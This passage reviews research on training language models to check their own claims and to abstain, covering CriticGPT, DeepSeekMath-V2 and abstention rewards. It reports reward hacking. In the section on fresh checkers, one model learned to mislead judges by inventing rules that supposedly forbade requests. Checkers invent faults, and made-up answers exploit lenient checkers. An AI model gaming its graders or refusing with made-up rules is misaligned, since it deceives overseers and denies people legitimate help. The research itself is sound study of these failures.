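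The false answer stays in the text, so the model learns how to react to it, but training doesn't reward the model for producing it.

The method was compared with two others. Knowledge probing trains a model to abstain on questions it used to get wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives percentages of the TriviaQA questions for three of the eight models. The last column shows how often the model knew the answer but withheld it.

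| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Known answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 77.0 | 22.0 | – |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 17% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 6% |
| Verification traces | 74.3 | 9.7 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 79.9 | 14.8 | – |
| Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 11% |
| Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 27% |
| Verification traces | 75.0 | 10.1 | 8% |
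| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 55.5 | 40.5 | – |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5 | 5.7 | 40% |
| Self-consistency | 14.8 | 1.7 | 73% |
| Verification traces | 50.0 | 13.7 | 14% |

Across all eight models, this version of the method withheld 6% to 14% of the known answers, more than the 0.4% to 5.7% drop in recall given in the paper's abstract. The best method depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. For Llama, verification traces score higher than self-consistency only if that penalty is less than about two points.

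Masking clearly helped in only three of the eight models, where it increased right answers and reduced wrong ones. In the other five it increased both, which looks more like a shift in response bias than better checking. Learning to abstain also depended on training with the model's own mistakes. Models trained on traces from a different model family rarely abstained.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models under each of three conditions: solving mathematics problems, only judging their own solutions, or alternating between the two. None of the conditions taught abstention. An exact check supplied the correct verdicts for judging. Each judging batch held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

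The table shows average accuracy on six tests of problem solving, then accuracy in judging another model's solutions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Solving: alternating | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
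| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to judge also taught the models to solve problems about as well as direct training did, and the 7B model needed only about a quarter as much text per problem. But the advantage in judging shrank from 16 points in the smallest model to less than one in the largest, so it may not carry over to bigger models. The result also depends on math problems having known answers. A model that learned to judge its factual claims from another model's verdicts could learn that model's errors.

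### Checkers that invent faults

A checker can confabulate too, by reporting a fault that isn't there. OpenAI had this problem with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it trained to review code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated criticisms of those programs, and these ratings were used as the reward in training.

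CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by favouring longer or shorter reviews, but they didn't know which balance would be best for training. Teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, partly because people deleted some of its comments.

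Rewarding a checker for correct verdicts doesn't prevent invented faults. Suppose a proof fails because of its third step. A checker that rejects it for an imaginary error in the fifth step still gives the right verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified this problem while training a checker to mark proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. They added a second checker, trained on experts' ratings, that looks at whether the reported faults exist and justify the mark. The first checker's reward became

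reward = format × (1 − |its mark − the expert's mark|) × second checker's rating

The format term is 1 if the checker lays out its review as required and 0 otherwise. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks were as accurate as before. But the second checker supplied both the reward and the rating, so some of this rise could be over-optimisation.

Shao and colleagues also rewarded the proof generator for assessing its own work, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the assessment. A model that rates its own flawed proof as worthless can earn 0.24, while one that rates it perfect earns nothing. But if the checker misses the flaw, the model that rates the proof perfect earns the full reward of 1, so the scheme encourages honest assessment only of errors the checker can find.

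Later work tries other ways to check criticisms. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model review a checker's verdict on each step of a solution, including whether the checker marked right steps as wrong, and combines the review with the verdict. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which checks images, has the checker draw a box around a fault instead of only describing it, so that a simple program can score the criticism. Using the generator as its own critic seems riskier. In *RLVP* (2026), such a critic was useful for finding hidden failures after the fact but collapsed when used as a training reward.

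### Credit for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (2025) uses the penalised rewards from the Ann Holt example, which give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false one. The model kept abstaining on some questions when trained with these three levels, whereas training with only right and wrong rewards quickly drove abstention almost to zero. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 19.1% reduction in hallucination from this kind of reward. In mathematics, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

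Training can also make a model abstain too often. Early on, the model may respond to a hard question with only wrong answers and "I don't know". In that case "I don't know" always has the higher advantage, as in the last column of the first table. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of this kind can make a model abstain so often that it stops learning. If every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group does nothing to correct the model.

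Whether abstaining earns more than guessing also depends on the checker. A made-up answer earns the point with probability f, the checker's false acceptance rate. If f is 71% and the penalty for a rejected answer is 1, a made-up answer still earns 0.42 on average, and the penalty has to exceed about 2.4 before abstaining earns more. A heavy penalty also applies to correct answers that the checker rejects. The relevant f is the rate for the most persuasive falsehoods the model can learn to write, which may be much higher than the average rate.

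### Fresh checkers and held-out labels

A second judge that plays no part in training can reveal over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family. A fixed bias would shift all of a judge's scores equally, so it can't explain a stronger judge's scores falling while the training judge's scores rise. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's scores levelled off or fell, but the weak judge's scores gave no reason to stop.

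Answers that mislead one judge may also mislead another. Liu and colleagues used labels from a larger judge to train judges that reason before they score. A small Llama model trained on these judges' scores also did very well with the larger judge. By reading its answers, the researchers found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of answering, partly by inventing rules that supposedly forbade the request. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the model won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Changing the larger judge's instructions did not stop the deception.

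Another option is to retrain the checker on the generator's newest answers, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did repeatedly. The checker reviewed each new proof several times, giving a mark each time. If the lowest mark was 0 or 0.5 and the second checker confirmed enough of the reviews that gave it, the proof got that mark. If no review found a valid fault, the proof got full marks. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with experts' judgments. Experts also graded the final model's proofs, which fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining the checker. If every review missed a fault, the faulty proof would be labelled correct in the next round's training data.

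Human labels can catch such errors if people compare the answers with sources or work through the proofs, and if developers keep some of these labels out of training. But people also miss errors. When CriticGPT reported problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, reviewers who saw its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that there was a serious problem. Second reviewers who saw no criticism gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers first called flawless. Some of the difference may arise because the criticism influenced the reviewers, so held-out labels need to come from people who checked the answers before seeing any model's verdict.
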